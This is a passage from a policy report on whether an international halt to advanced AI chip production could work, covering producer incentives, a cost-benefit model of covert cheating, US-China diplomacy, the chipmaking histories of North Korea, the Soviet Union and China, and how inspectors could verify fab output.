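Given these figures, the leading country would prefer to freeze production now, while the country behind would prefer to wait until it has caught up. Equal votes on a council would not change the gap between their stocks of chips. A cap that let China build more while the United States only replaced its old chips could help, but Washington would then be giving away a lead that it has spent four years protecting with export controls.

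### What the producers would lose

Taiwan would lose the most. TrendForce's figures for the second quarter of 2026 imply that TSMC earned about $39 billion from contract chipmaking. Closing its 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm lines would cost it roughly 69% of that, or about $27 billion a quarter and more than $100 billion a year. A halt that spared phone and computer processors would cost less.

The chip industry has made Taiwan's stock market the fifth-largest in the world, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align* (2026). Taiwan's leaders had already expressed discomfort about restricting the industry when they were considering only a curb on AI chip sales to China, in line with American policy. At the time, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of these chips to China as a crime. A government this reluctant to restrict sales to a hostile country is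 unlikely to volunteer to halt production entirely.

Washington might pressure Taiwan to join, but the early critic of Branwen's essay doubted this would work, because Taipei could seek the protection of China's nuclear arsenal instead. An agreement that included China would remove that option, but it would also involve Taiwan shutting down its most valuable industry under a council on which Beijing had a veto. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their fabs helps protect them from invasion, and no payment could easily replace that protection.

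The other producers would also lose a lot. South Korea would lose its lead in high-bandwidth memory. The roughly 65 EUV machines ASML has planned for the year are worth nearly €16 billion at recent average prices. The United States would have to idle TSMC's new fabs in Arizona and end Nvidia's sales of new chips.

China would lose the least revenue. SMIC earned only about $2.9 billion from contract chipmaking in the second quarter, most of it from older kinds of chip. But Beijing is building its own industry so that it doesn't depend on American permission, and a halt would force it to stop partway.

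Much of the immediate cost would therefore fall on countries other than the two essential members. The rest of the world could in principle compensate these countries. Compensation would cost less than the lost revenue, because a closed fab doesn't have to buy chemicals and electricity. But nobody has proposed who would pay or for how long.

Countries without fabs have other reasons to stay out. In a post about states outside its proposed agreement, MIRI points out that members have to pay for monitoring non-members. This costs the most at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. It is hardest on small countries, which have less money and less developed intelligence services. AI companies outside the agreement could also undercut those that have to comply with it, so firms in undecided countries would lobby against joining, and reluctance to join could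 spread.

To deal with this, the great powers would pay most of the early costs, and members would refuse to sell chips to outsiders and ban imports of their AI services. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples. These aren't very encouraging. North Korea left the NPT, endured the sanctions and still has nuclear weapons.

### When cheating pays

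Suppose a government has signed and is considering a covert fab, one hidden from inspectors and foreign intelligence. Let *p* be the chance that others detect it, *B* the gain if they don't, *L* the penalty if they do, and *C* the cost of the project, which the government pays either way. If complying counts as zero, cheating pays on average when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL* + *C*

which rearranges to

*p* < (*B* − *C*) / (*B* + *L*).

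The units are arbitrary and the numbers below are invented. They only show how the threshold moves.

| Case | *B* | *L* | *C* | Cheating pays if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain | 100 | 200 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Modest gain, expensive project | 100 | 200 | 100 | never pays |
| Huge gain | 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 0.825 |
| Huge gain, expensive project | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Huge gain, harsher penalty | 1,000 | 2,300 | 10 | 0.30 |

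A 30% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that expects a modest gain, such as extra income from selling chips. Inspectors would need a better than 82.5% chance of finding the fab to deter a government that expects AI to make it the world's dominant power. Other countries would have to make the penalty more than eleven times as severe to lower that threshold to 30%. The cost of a fab, which is central to Branwen's argument, completely deters a government seeking extra income but hardly affects one seeking dominance.

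The strongest reason to expect cheating is that the more powerful people think AI will be, the more a state stands to gain by breaking an agreement, even though the case for having one is also stronger.

Some of the factors the model omits would make cheating harder. A covert fab would take years to build and run, which gives inspectors several chances to find it. If they had an independent 20% chance each year, their chance over five years would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. That would be enough to deter the government that expects a modest gain, but not the one that expects dominance. The real figure could be lower, because inspectors who miss a fab one year may well miss it the next. The fab might also fail to produce working chips. If a project has only a one in ten chance of success, a prize of 1,000 is worth 100 on average, and the threshold falls back to 30%. Whether inspectors could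 reach these detection rates depends on how hard it is to hide a fab, which this report discusses later.

Other omissions make cheating look harder than it is. Detection doesn't guarantee punishment, because other governments have to agree on the evidence and then accept the consequences of sanctions or sabotage. If they punished only half of detected violations, the expected penalty in the first case would fall from 200 to 100, and the threshold would rise to 45%.

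Suspicion has a similar effect. If a government thinks its rival is cheating, a secret programme has the added benefit of keeping it from falling behind. If this is worth another 100, *B* doubles in the first case and the threshold rises to 47.5%. Two governments that would prefer to comply could therefore both cheat because neither trusts the other. The same problem could also lead countries to defect openly. According to MIRI, countries that discover a secret project will probably try to sabotage it, but they may leave the agreement and join the race if they have their own hardware and aren't sure the sabotage will work.

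The formula also assumes that a state decides as one person weighing average outcomes. But a leader might gain personally from a programme whose penalty falls mostly on the public, or might refuse any risk of confrontation with both Washington and Beijing.

### If the forbidden AI would destroy its maker

All of this assumes that a state that cheats successfully ends up better off. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at MIRI disagree. They think that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, including its makers, so no state would gain by building it.

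The formula can include this belief. Suppose a government thinks that if nobody stops its secret programme, there is a probability *d* that the programme will end in a disaster costing *X*. The gain from undetected cheating is then no longer *B* but

(1 − *d*)*B* − *dX*.

If cheating brings the huge gain of 1,000 at a cost of 10, and the disaster is ten times as bad as the gain is good (*X* = 10,000), then cheating with no chance of detection breaks even when *d* = 990 / 11,000, or 9%. A government that put the danger above 9% would have no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

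That figure is fairly low, so what governments believe about AI could matter more than how well they inspect one another. But a general belief that superintelligence is dangerous is not enough. A government might hold that belief and still trust its own scientists to control superintelligence, in which case its *d* is small. Or it might plan to stop before the dangerous point and use its secret chips for weaker AI that helps its army or economy. MIRI expects companies outside the agreement to work close to that point too, since they would keep the profits and would not have to pay for the damage if they passed it.

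A government may also be convinced that someone else will build superintelligence no matter what it does. It would then expect disaster whether or not it cheats, so it would have less reason to hold back. It could still refuse to add to the danger, or it could decide that its own scientists would be more careful than its rival's. Fear of AI can hold an agreement together only if each of the main governments shares it and believes that the others do too.

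### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government talks in public as if it believed that. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called superintelligence, his preferred term for AI, "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of it.

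Trump has already rejected a much milder idea than a halt. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most powerful models. According to Hsiao's *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (2026), Trump replied that America must stay ahead of China, while President Xi Jinping was at the BRICS summit in New Delhi promoting a China-led network of open-source AI for developing countries. Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

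The US and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations in September, Zhang reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

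In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. Its first result is to be a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A warning channel could reduce the suspicion that makes cheating attractive, but it doesn't limit either country's chips.

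Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks mentions this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News both leaders wanted regulations. That is hard to reconcile with what he said at the summit the same week.

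The two governments are still competing over chips. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten its export controls again. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers* reports that the new rule would require licences for AI chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that have more computing power than about 750 H100s and could serve companies from China and other restricted countries. The rule would restrict who receives chips but still allow production to grow.

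Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about the motive, Beijing is accepting worse chips now to have its own factories later, and would presumably want a great deal in return for closing them.

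American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. In an early October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (josefely, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, 2026). Some members of Congress want to act on this concern.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department sets safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. That threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's. The bill also calls for international agreements to stop other countries from building superintelligence, as Tom's Guide explains in *A new bill could ban powerful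 AI in the US*.

Both versions of the bill went to committee, and Sanders plans to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill's main provisions cover training and releasing AI, not chip production. Earlier in 2026, Sanders and other lawmakers also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres, which would reduce demand for chips but leave the fabs open.

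The MATCH Act is the proposal in Congress that comes closest to targeting chip production. It would restrict exports of immersion lithography machines to China and the servicing of machines already there. It would need the cooperation of allies, above all the Netherlands, whose most important company would lose much of its market for these machines. According to ChinaTalk, the aim is to preserve the American lead in computing power into the 2030s. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect the same aim behind an American proposal for a worldwide halt.

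## What a state outside the agreement could build: North Korea, the Soviet Union and China

If Washington and Beijing agreed to a halt, some governments would still stay out, and one of them might build the chips that everyone else had given up. People who raise this worry usually mention North Korea, because it built nuclear weapons against the wishes of nearly every other country. The Soviet Union and China are harder tests, because both had far more money and engineers than North Korea and tried to build a chip industry while Western governments restricted what they could buy.

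### North Korea's attempts at chipmaking

North Korea has long been interested in semiconductors. *North Korea's Electronics Industry*, a history on GlobalSecurity.org, describes early transistors made in a laboratory and semiconductor materials still at laboratory scale in the 1970s. A factory that opened in 1970 with Chinese support made 1950s-type vacuum tubes, the bulky devices that transistors replaced.

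The most serious attempt began in 1979, when the United Nations Development Programme started work in Pyongyang and the government asked it for a chip factory. According to *The Information Technology Industry in North Korea* (Komiyama 2019), Western companies hesitated to bid because they feared breaking the CoCom export controls. A company with strong ties to the Indian government won the contract and handed over the plant in the winter of 1986. The plant managed to make simple circuits, but its electricity supply was unstable and the North Korean and Indian engineers had trouble communicating. Komiyama doubts that these were the only problems. A chip plant also needs foreign equipment, foreign materials and a mass market, and North Korea had poor access to all three.

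*Pyongyang Semiconductor Factory*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, seems to describe the same plant. American and South Korean government sources believe the factory makes electronic components for missiles. But a defector who worked at another North Korean factory from 1986 to 1993 said the country was buying circuits for its rockets, tanks and submarines from Japan and the Soviet Union, and later from Russia. The weapons programme needed imported chips even though it had first claim on the country's resources.

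In a 1988 plan, North Korea's government promised large-scale integrated circuits, but its long-term plan announced in 2006 focused on software. Komiyama infers that the leadership quietly gave up on chipmaking sometime between 2001 and 2006. He also argues that the effort left the country with more trained engineers than its economy could use, and that this surplus may have contributed to its cyberattacks.

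North Korea appears to have renewed its interest in making chips. South Korean authorities count three semiconductor plants operating in North Korea, according to *North Korea Seeks AI Collaboration With Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025). *North Korean hackers target South Korean chipmakers* (Hollingworth, 2024) reports that hackers stole product design drawings and photographs of factories from at least two South Korean companies in December 2023 and February 2024. South Korea's intelligence service thinks Pyongyang wants to start its own chip industry.

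Drawings would help, but they contain little tacit knowledge, and a fab needs many engineers who have it. SMIC had about 20,000 employees in 2023 and TSMC had 84,000 in 2025, according to figures collected by Scher and colleagues.

The best evidence that North Korea could make advanced chips comes from its arms factories. Experts credit a decade of investment in automated machining with helping the country develop nuclear missiles much faster than the United States and the Soviet Union did, according to Defense News' *Long sought manufacturing gains are boosting North Korea arms buildup* (2025). Sanctions haven't stopped it from learning precision manufacturing. But a good machine tool is accurate to about a micrometre, while the layers of an advanced chip have to align to within a few nanometres, which is several hundred times more precise.

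### What one fab would cost North Korea

North Korea's national income in 2025 was about $33.8 billion, or 1.8% of South Korea's, according to a Bank of Korea estimate in The Korea Times (2026). The estimate is rough. Jones, in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea’s Economic Recovery*, points out that the bank has to use South Korean prices, because the North has not published regular national accounts since the 1960s. Exports earned about $470 million, according to Thairath, a Thai news outlet. (Jones gives $4.7 billion, but he also puts them below 0.1% of South Korea's exports, which fits only the smaller figure.)

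According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, a leading-edge fab costs about $20 billion, and the plant TSMC was planning for its "1 nm" node in 2028 would cost more than $32 billion. The TSMC plant would take nearly everything North Korea produces in a year. Branwen cites an estimate that the country's original nuclear programme cost several per cent of its GDP each year for decades. At 3% of today's income, that would be about $1 billion a year.

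These figures leave out theft, North Korea's most profitable activity. North Korean hackers stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis reported in Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). In October 2026, thieves took $6.36 billion from the exchange Binance, most of it in about 20 minutes. That brought North Korea's total since 2017 to $12.8 billion, including $7.4 billion in 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*.

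| North Korean resource | Amount | Equivalent of one $20 billion fab |
|---|---|---|
| National income, 2025 | $33.8 billion | 59% of a year's income |
| Exports, 2025 | $0.47 billion | 43 years of exports |
| Nuclear programme, if 3% of income | $1 billion a year | 20 years of spending |
| Stolen cryptocurrency, 2025 | $2 billion | 10 years of theft |
| Stolen cryptocurrency, 2017 to October 2026 | $12.8 billion | 1.6 times the total |

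The total stolen is uncertain. Chainalysis counted $6.75 billion through 2025, while TRM Labs' figures imply $5.4 billion. The FBI blames a North Korean group called TraderTraitor for the Binance theft, but President Trump said "We don't know if it's North Korea", according to Prothom Alo's *FBI says North Korea behind USD 6b crypto theft from Binance* (2026).

The thieves also cannot spend everything they take. Companies and governments froze more than $2.7 billion of the Binance money, and the Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain over $1.2 billion of that, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026). But TRM Labs found that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer can freeze. Excluding the frozen money, the year's thefts came to about $4.7 billion, or ten times North Korea's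 exports for 2025.

At that rate, the regime could pay for a fab in a little over four years, if it spent nothing on missiles. Poverty is therefore a weaker barrier than it appears from the income figures. Getting chipmaking machines would be harder, because the companies that make them are in countries that enforce sanctions against North Korea, and some of the machines have only one maker. The regime might use money from theft to buy second-hand equipment through middlemen, but a fab needs every type of machine, along with parts and people to service them.

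Electricity would be another problem. Jones reports that in March 2026 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, named electricity and coal as bottlenecks for the whole economy. A fab is very sensitive to power failures, as Toshiba's accidents showed. But the regime could solve this with a dedicated power station. Branwen estimated that one large enough for a 60-megawatt fab would have cost at most $420 million in 2012, a small fraction of the fab's price.

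### Crude bombs and the latest chips

North Korea's bomb shows that a poor and isolated state can reproduce a technology from the 1940s. In *Slowing Moore’s Law*, Branwen uses a thought experiment to argue that this is little evidence that such a state could keep up with advances in chips. In one version, described earlier, North Korea must double the power of its bombs every 18 months. In another, it must double the number of countries with the bomb, arming one new country in the first 18 months, two in the next 18 and four in the 18 after that. In the third, it must double its number of warheads every 18 months, which would require far more uranium mining and many new reactors, and would soon bankrupt it.

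The third version is the closest to AI chips, because the number a country has matters most. Unlike crude bombs, a handful of which can deter an invasion, crude processors are no use for training AI in small numbers. A personal computer's processor from the mid-1990s could perform roughly 10^8 operations a second. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 10^15, so matching it would take ten million of the old processors, even if connecting them caused no loss of speed. At 10 watts each, they would use 100 megawatts. North Korea's only well-documented chip plant made much simpler circuits than these old processors.

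A state would need far fewer modern chips, since 32 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about a year. A state like North Korea would therefore do much better to buy or steal chips than to make them.

Branwen's argument doesn't fully carry over to a halt, because his outsider falls behind only while everyone else keeps improving, and under a halt they would stop. A country five years behind might then need only five years to catch up. This matters a great deal for a more capable country, but hardly at all for North Korea, which is decades behind.

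### The Soviet Union's long attempt to copy the West

The Soviet Union had excellent physicists, a huge defence budget and a town near Moscow, Zelenograd, devoted to microelectronics. But from the 1960s, its leaders increasingly relied on copying Western designs. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc had compatible machines in the early 1970s. Soviet factories later made working copies of Intel processors.

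CoCom blocked sales of the best chips and chipmaking equipment, so Soviet agents bought them through front companies. In the late 1970s, a network run by Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, shipped roughly $10 million worth of such equipment from California. In 1981 and 1982, a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents that made the size of the Soviet effort clearer. An American official who worked on the response later wrote that the United States used the KGB's shopping list to slip the Soviets faulty chips and designs.

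The smuggling helped, and in the mid-1980s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet lag in microelectronics had shrunk from about a decade to around five years. But the Soviets never caught up, and they had particular trouble making advanced chips reliably in large numbers. Soviet engineers couldn't start copying a chip until it existed, and while they worked out how to make it, American and Japanese companies were designing the next one. Copying also became harder with each generation because more of the difficulty lay in the manufacturing process, which engineers couldn't learn just by examining a finished chip.

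This record, which people often cite as evidence that export controls work, is less reassuring about a halt. If the Soviet Union in 1985 could make what the West had made in 1980, it was advancing about as fast as the West, and it could have caught up if Western companies had stopped in 1980.

But the Soviets depended on machines from Western factories that were still making them. If a halt also stopped the production of new machines, a state trying to catch up would have to rely on used ones or build its own. That would be much harder today than around 1980, when several companies in the United States and Japan sold leading lithography machines. EUV machines now come only from ASML.

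Russia inherited much of the Soviet industry but can't make chips suitable for advanced AI. A former South Korean diplomat who had worked in Moscow told NK News, a Seoul-based news outlet, that Russia relies heavily on imports for them, according to The Moscow Times.

### China's partial success

China is the strongest test because it is trying to build almost every part of the supply chain. MIRI describes China's progress as slow, which is fair if the comparison is with TSMC. It is less clear that China has progressed slowly enough to be harmless outside an agreement.

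The American controls of October 2022 aimed to keep Chinese fabs from making advanced chips. In August 2023, the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC, which relied on imported DUV machines and other foreign equipment. SMIC had to use DUV because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. China can still import some chipmaking equipment, and a country that couldn't import any would have a much harder time.

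Estimates of China's AI chip production vary widely. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The number of Huawei-branded chips is also an unreliable measure of Chinese manufacturing, because TSMC made many of the processors before discovering that they were going to Huawei.

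Yield is harder still to establish. The Financial Times, also relying on unnamed people, reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in about a year. In the simple model *Y* = e^(−*AD*), the yield of a chip of fixed size rises from 20% to 40% when the density of defects falls to

ln 0.4 / ln 0.2 ≈ 0.57

of its earlier value. SMIC would therefore have removed about 43% of the defects and got twice as many working chips from each wafer. A yield of 40% would be poor for a company that had to compete on price, but a government that wanted the chips badly enough could accept it.

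Memory may hold China back more than processors do, since no Chinese company yet appears in the market figures for high-bandwidth memory. Without a domestic supply, Huawei would have to use stockpiled foreign memory or settle for slower chips.

China is also reportedly working on its own EUV machine. In December 2025, Reuters, relying entirely on unnamed sources, reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but it hadn't yet made a working chip. According to the report, the government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

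Even if that account is accurate, a prototype that produces light is far from being a machine that a factory can use. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first EUV prototype to chips that customers could buy. China should be faster, because it knows the method works and can hire people who have done it. But it must make mirrors as good as Zeiss's and build machines that run day and night.

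But China doesn't need EUV to build dangerous amounts of computing power. Nvidia's A100, which developers used to train many of the leading models of the early 2020s, is a 7 nm chip. It is about a third as fast as the H100, so around a hundred of them could perform 10^24 operations in a year. Outside the agreement, China could make far more than a hundred comparable chips with the machines it already has. The United States and its allies could limit the number by cutting off parts and servicing, but a halt without China would at best gain some time.

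### Incentives to join and penalties for staying out

Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an agreement with China as a founding member, so the rules for non-members are mostly meant for weaker states.

The main incentive is access to computing power. MIRI proposes letting members use the coalition's supervised clusters for socially beneficial work, and suggests that rich members give poorer ones technical help. This could be quite valuable to a country with no AI chips of its own, but the country would have to trust the United States and China not to cut off access in a dispute about something else.

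A country that stayed out of the agreement would face the bans on chips, chipmaking machines and AI services described earlier, along with restrictions on raw materials. It could keep the chips it already had, but these would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

To keep outsiders from getting help, other rules would make it illegal for a member's citizens and companies to fund, teach, equip or work on banned AI research anywhere in the world. MIRI is particularly worried about researchers moving abroad, since few people can do this work and even a handful could make a big difference to an outsider. It suggests paying them to do safer research at home and discouraging them from travelling to rogue states. Members could also secretly move their banned research to a country outside the agreement, which would have no duty to admit inspectors.

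Article X of the draft encourages, but doesn't require, members to spy on possible AI projects in outside countries. If they find evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against it. Members should normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware with military force. The draft justifies this by extending the UN Charter's right of self-defence to let members attack before superintelligence exists.

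The draft also limits the use of force. A state that attacks must publicly state its targets and its conditions for stopping. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the draft requires no vote beforehand, so one member could bomb a data centre based on its own reading of the evidence.

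It is unclear whether Article XII would cover a chip factory. The draft allows action against a state whose activities are "aimed at developing or deploying ASI" (artificial superintelligence). An outside government could say that its fab was meant to make chips for phones, weather forecasts or missiles. Members would then have to show what it intended, or wait until it had built a large data centre. Waiting would remove much of the advantage of controlling production, because a fab takes years to build and its chips can be dispersed once they exist.

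### Would the penalties work?

North Korea, which MIRI cites as a precedent, is a much better example of punishment than of prevention. The UN imposed its toughest sanctions in 2017, but by 2025 the country's economy was larger than in 2017, according to Bank of Korea figures cited by Jones.

The nuclear programme has grown too. Davenport (2026) reports in *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* that in June 2026 state media showed Kim Jong Un among rows of centrifuges at a new uranium enrichment plant, part of a plan to strengthen the country's nuclear forces "exponentially". According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Expanding Production of Uranium and Conventional Missiles* (2026), one expert counted about 4,600 centrifuges, and another thought they could produce 100–200 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. A simple bomb needs about 25 kilograms, so that would be enough for four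 to eight more bombs each year.

North Korea also tried to build a chip industry, under many of the same restrictions it faced when building nuclear weapons, and apparently gave up. CoCom kept Western bidders away from its first plant, and the country still imports most of its electronic parts. This makes the North Korean case more favourable to a chip agreement than MIRI's use of it suggests. It doesn't prove that restrictions stopped the chip industry, because the regime wanted the bomb much more than chips, and the famine of the 1990s would have hurt the industry even without sanctions. If Kim came to see AI as he sees nuclear weapons, he would try much harder to make chips.

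The case for force relies on precedents from other countries. Scher and colleagues cite several, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly created and that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. They also cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to comply with weapons inspections. These attacks weaken Branwen's 2012 prediction that no country would ever bomb a fab to delay AGI. He based it on American restraint towards the Soviet Union in the 1940s, but governments have been much less restrained with weaker countries.

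Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. North Korea has them, so a government thinking of bombing a data centre there would have to consider nuclear retaliation against Seoul or Tokyo. The threat of destruction is therefore most credible against states outside the agreement that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

### The outsiders that matter more

The countries that could do the most harm by staying out of the agreement are those that already make advanced chips or own large numbers of them. North Korea gets more attention in this debate than its chip industry warrants.

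If South Korea refused to join, it could make complete AI chips straight away. SK Hynix and Samsung together supply 83% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and Samsung has its own 2 nm process and a stock of EUV machines. Production would run into problems only as those machines needed foreign parts. Taiwan could also make and package processors straight away, but it would need memory from abroad, although Micron, a large American memory maker, operates there. Japan and the Netherlands make few leading AI chips, but they could keep other states outside the agreement supplied with chipmaking machines.

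These four depend on the United States for much of their security and on China for much of their trade, so the two powers could together put enormous pressure on them. MIRI similarly says that most countries with many AI chips rely heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. It argues that if these two powers and their close allies joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. The records of North Korea and Russia support this. But the claim depends on all the allies joining, and it applies only to making new chips, while a rich country could start with a large stock of imported ones.

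A powerful protector can weaken almost every penalty in the draft. North Korea, for example, has recovered with help from Russia and China. Russia has paid for North Korean shells, missiles and troops with food, oil and weapons technology, and has signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea, as Jones describes. China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2024. Xi visited North Korea in June 2026, and monthly trade between China and North Korea had reached $325.8 million that April, the highest in eight years, according to ISW's *Korean Peninsula Update, June 16, 2026* (2026). Russia and China can also veto new sanctions in the UN Security Council, and an attack on a country that either has promised to defend could start a much larger war.

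Russia could protect an AI project in Pyongyang from sanctions and perhaps from bombs, but it would struggle to supply the chips because it lacks them itself. The head of the AI Institute at Kim Il Sung University is sending researchers to Russia and other countries but concedes that sanctions significantly hinder this cooperation, according to The Moscow Times.

China is the only likely protector that could supply a country outside the agreement with both AI chips and some of the machines to make them. If China joined the agreement and kept its promise not to do this, North Korea would have only what it could smuggle. If China stayed out, it would be a far greater threat to the halt than any country it protected.

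## Whether a chip factory can be hidden

A government could also sign the agreement and then make advanced chips in secret. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how it might do this and proposes checks, most of them adapted from nuclear inspections. The managers of a declared fab could report fewer chips than they make, or install machines that inspectors don't know about. The government could also build a secret fab, or claim to have destroyed chipmaking machines that its officials had moved elsewhere.

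If a government truthfully declares every site with chipmaking machines, every machine and everything the machines produce, Baker reasons, it can't be making chips in secret. Inspectors therefore have three declarations to test. (Finished chips can also disappear after leaving the fab, which is the subject of the next section.)

### Cheating inside a declared fab

To catch managers who under-report their output, Baker suggests putting counters on the machines or their power supply, comparing the fab's purchases of materials with its declared output, and checking everything that leaves the site. These checks would work well for counting wafers, but managers could still understate how many chips on each wafer work and divert the undeclared ones.

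Suppose a fab makes AI chips on 20,000 wafers a month, the capacity TSMC first announced for Arizona, and each wafer has room for 60 large chips. The fab would make 14.4 million chips a year, including defective ones. Its managers could keep 216,000 working chips a year off the books by understating the yield by 1.5 percentage points. Yields can easily change by that much without any cheating. Huawei's yields reportedly improved by an average of roughly 1.6 points a month.

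Inspectors could attend the tests that separate working chips from faulty ones, and keep the rejects. But chipmakers closely guard their yield figures, and engineers can salvage many faulty chips. Even a chip that a company rejects in good faith might be good enough for a government that can't get anything better.

Searches at the gates wouldn't help much, since all 216,000 bare processors would fit in a bathtub.

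A complete ban on AI chips would make this kind of cheating much harder, because the fab would have no legal AI chips to hide the illegal ones among. The managers would have to make them on a line meant for something else, such as phone processors. An inspector could recognise the wafers by eye, since AI chips of 8 cm² form a much coarser grid than phone processors of 1 cm².

Random checks would also find these wafers quickly. Baker gives a formula for sampling chips in data centres that works equally well here. If a share *m* of the items break the rules, the number that inspectors must check to have a probability *p* of finding at least one is

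*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *m*).

If 1,000 of the fab's 20,000 wafers a month carried AI chips, *m* would be 5%, and checking 45 wafers would give a 90% chance of finding one. The managers couldn't easily clear the line before a surprise visit, because each wafer spends about three months in production.

To find undeclared machines, inspectors would search the fab, compare the building with its plans to check for secret rooms, and monitor purchases and deliveries. Sampling doesn't help much in finding a single extra machine. If there were one among 1,000, the formula would require about 2,300 checks, so counting every machine would be quicker. This is practical for lithography machines, which are large and few. But a fab can also raise its output by upgrading existing machines, so inspectors would need to know both where each machine was and what it could do.

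There are few enough modern fabs to inspect. According to Baker, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each report fewer than 20, or fewer than 80 in total. The IAEA already safeguards about 700 nuclear facilities and takes a full inventory of most of them every year. Disrupting production would probably be a bigger problem than finding enough inspectors. Baker's cost estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and Baker concedes that the cost could otherwise be much higher.

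Inspecting chip factories could also expose trade secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think inspectors would learn little of value from visiting a data centre, since they would see only the layout and equipment they had come to check. But a fab's layout and equipment are among its trade secrets, so TSMC would not want a Chinese engineer to spend weeks in its clean rooms, even for an honest inspection.

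### Production off the books

The history of other illegal goods suggests that a declared fab is a more likely source of secret chips than a hidden one. *Slowing Moore's Law* points out that counterfeit electronics usually come from legitimate factories. Some specialise in counterfeits with the approval of local officials. Others run a "shadow shift" when they are supposed to be idle.

Secret drug laboratories are common, but they tend to be small and use old methods. Chemists have known how to make heroin, for example, for more than a century. Secret producers have done much worse with complicated goods. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, tried to make 1,000 assault rifles and completed one working prototype.

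A declared fab already has the machines, the staff and a good reason to buy materials. Its managers may not know they are breaking the rules, as happened when TSMC made processors for Huawei.

Branwen gives no figures for counterfeits, and a government could spend far more on a secret factory than any counterfeiter could. The comparison with counterfeiting is still a good reason to put the first inspectors in declared fabs.

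### What gives a hidden fab away

A large fab is very hard to build discreetly. According to *Slowing Moore's Law*, Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona needed 45,000 tons of steel and the world's largest land-based crane, which arrived in about 250 truckloads. The builders removed about 670,000 cubic metres of earth. Intel uses so much cement that it builds cement plants on its sites.

In a 2024 MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart judge that satellites can already be used to look for fabs under construction. But they warn that satellites may struggle to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings. A fab could presumably be mistaken for another kind of building too.

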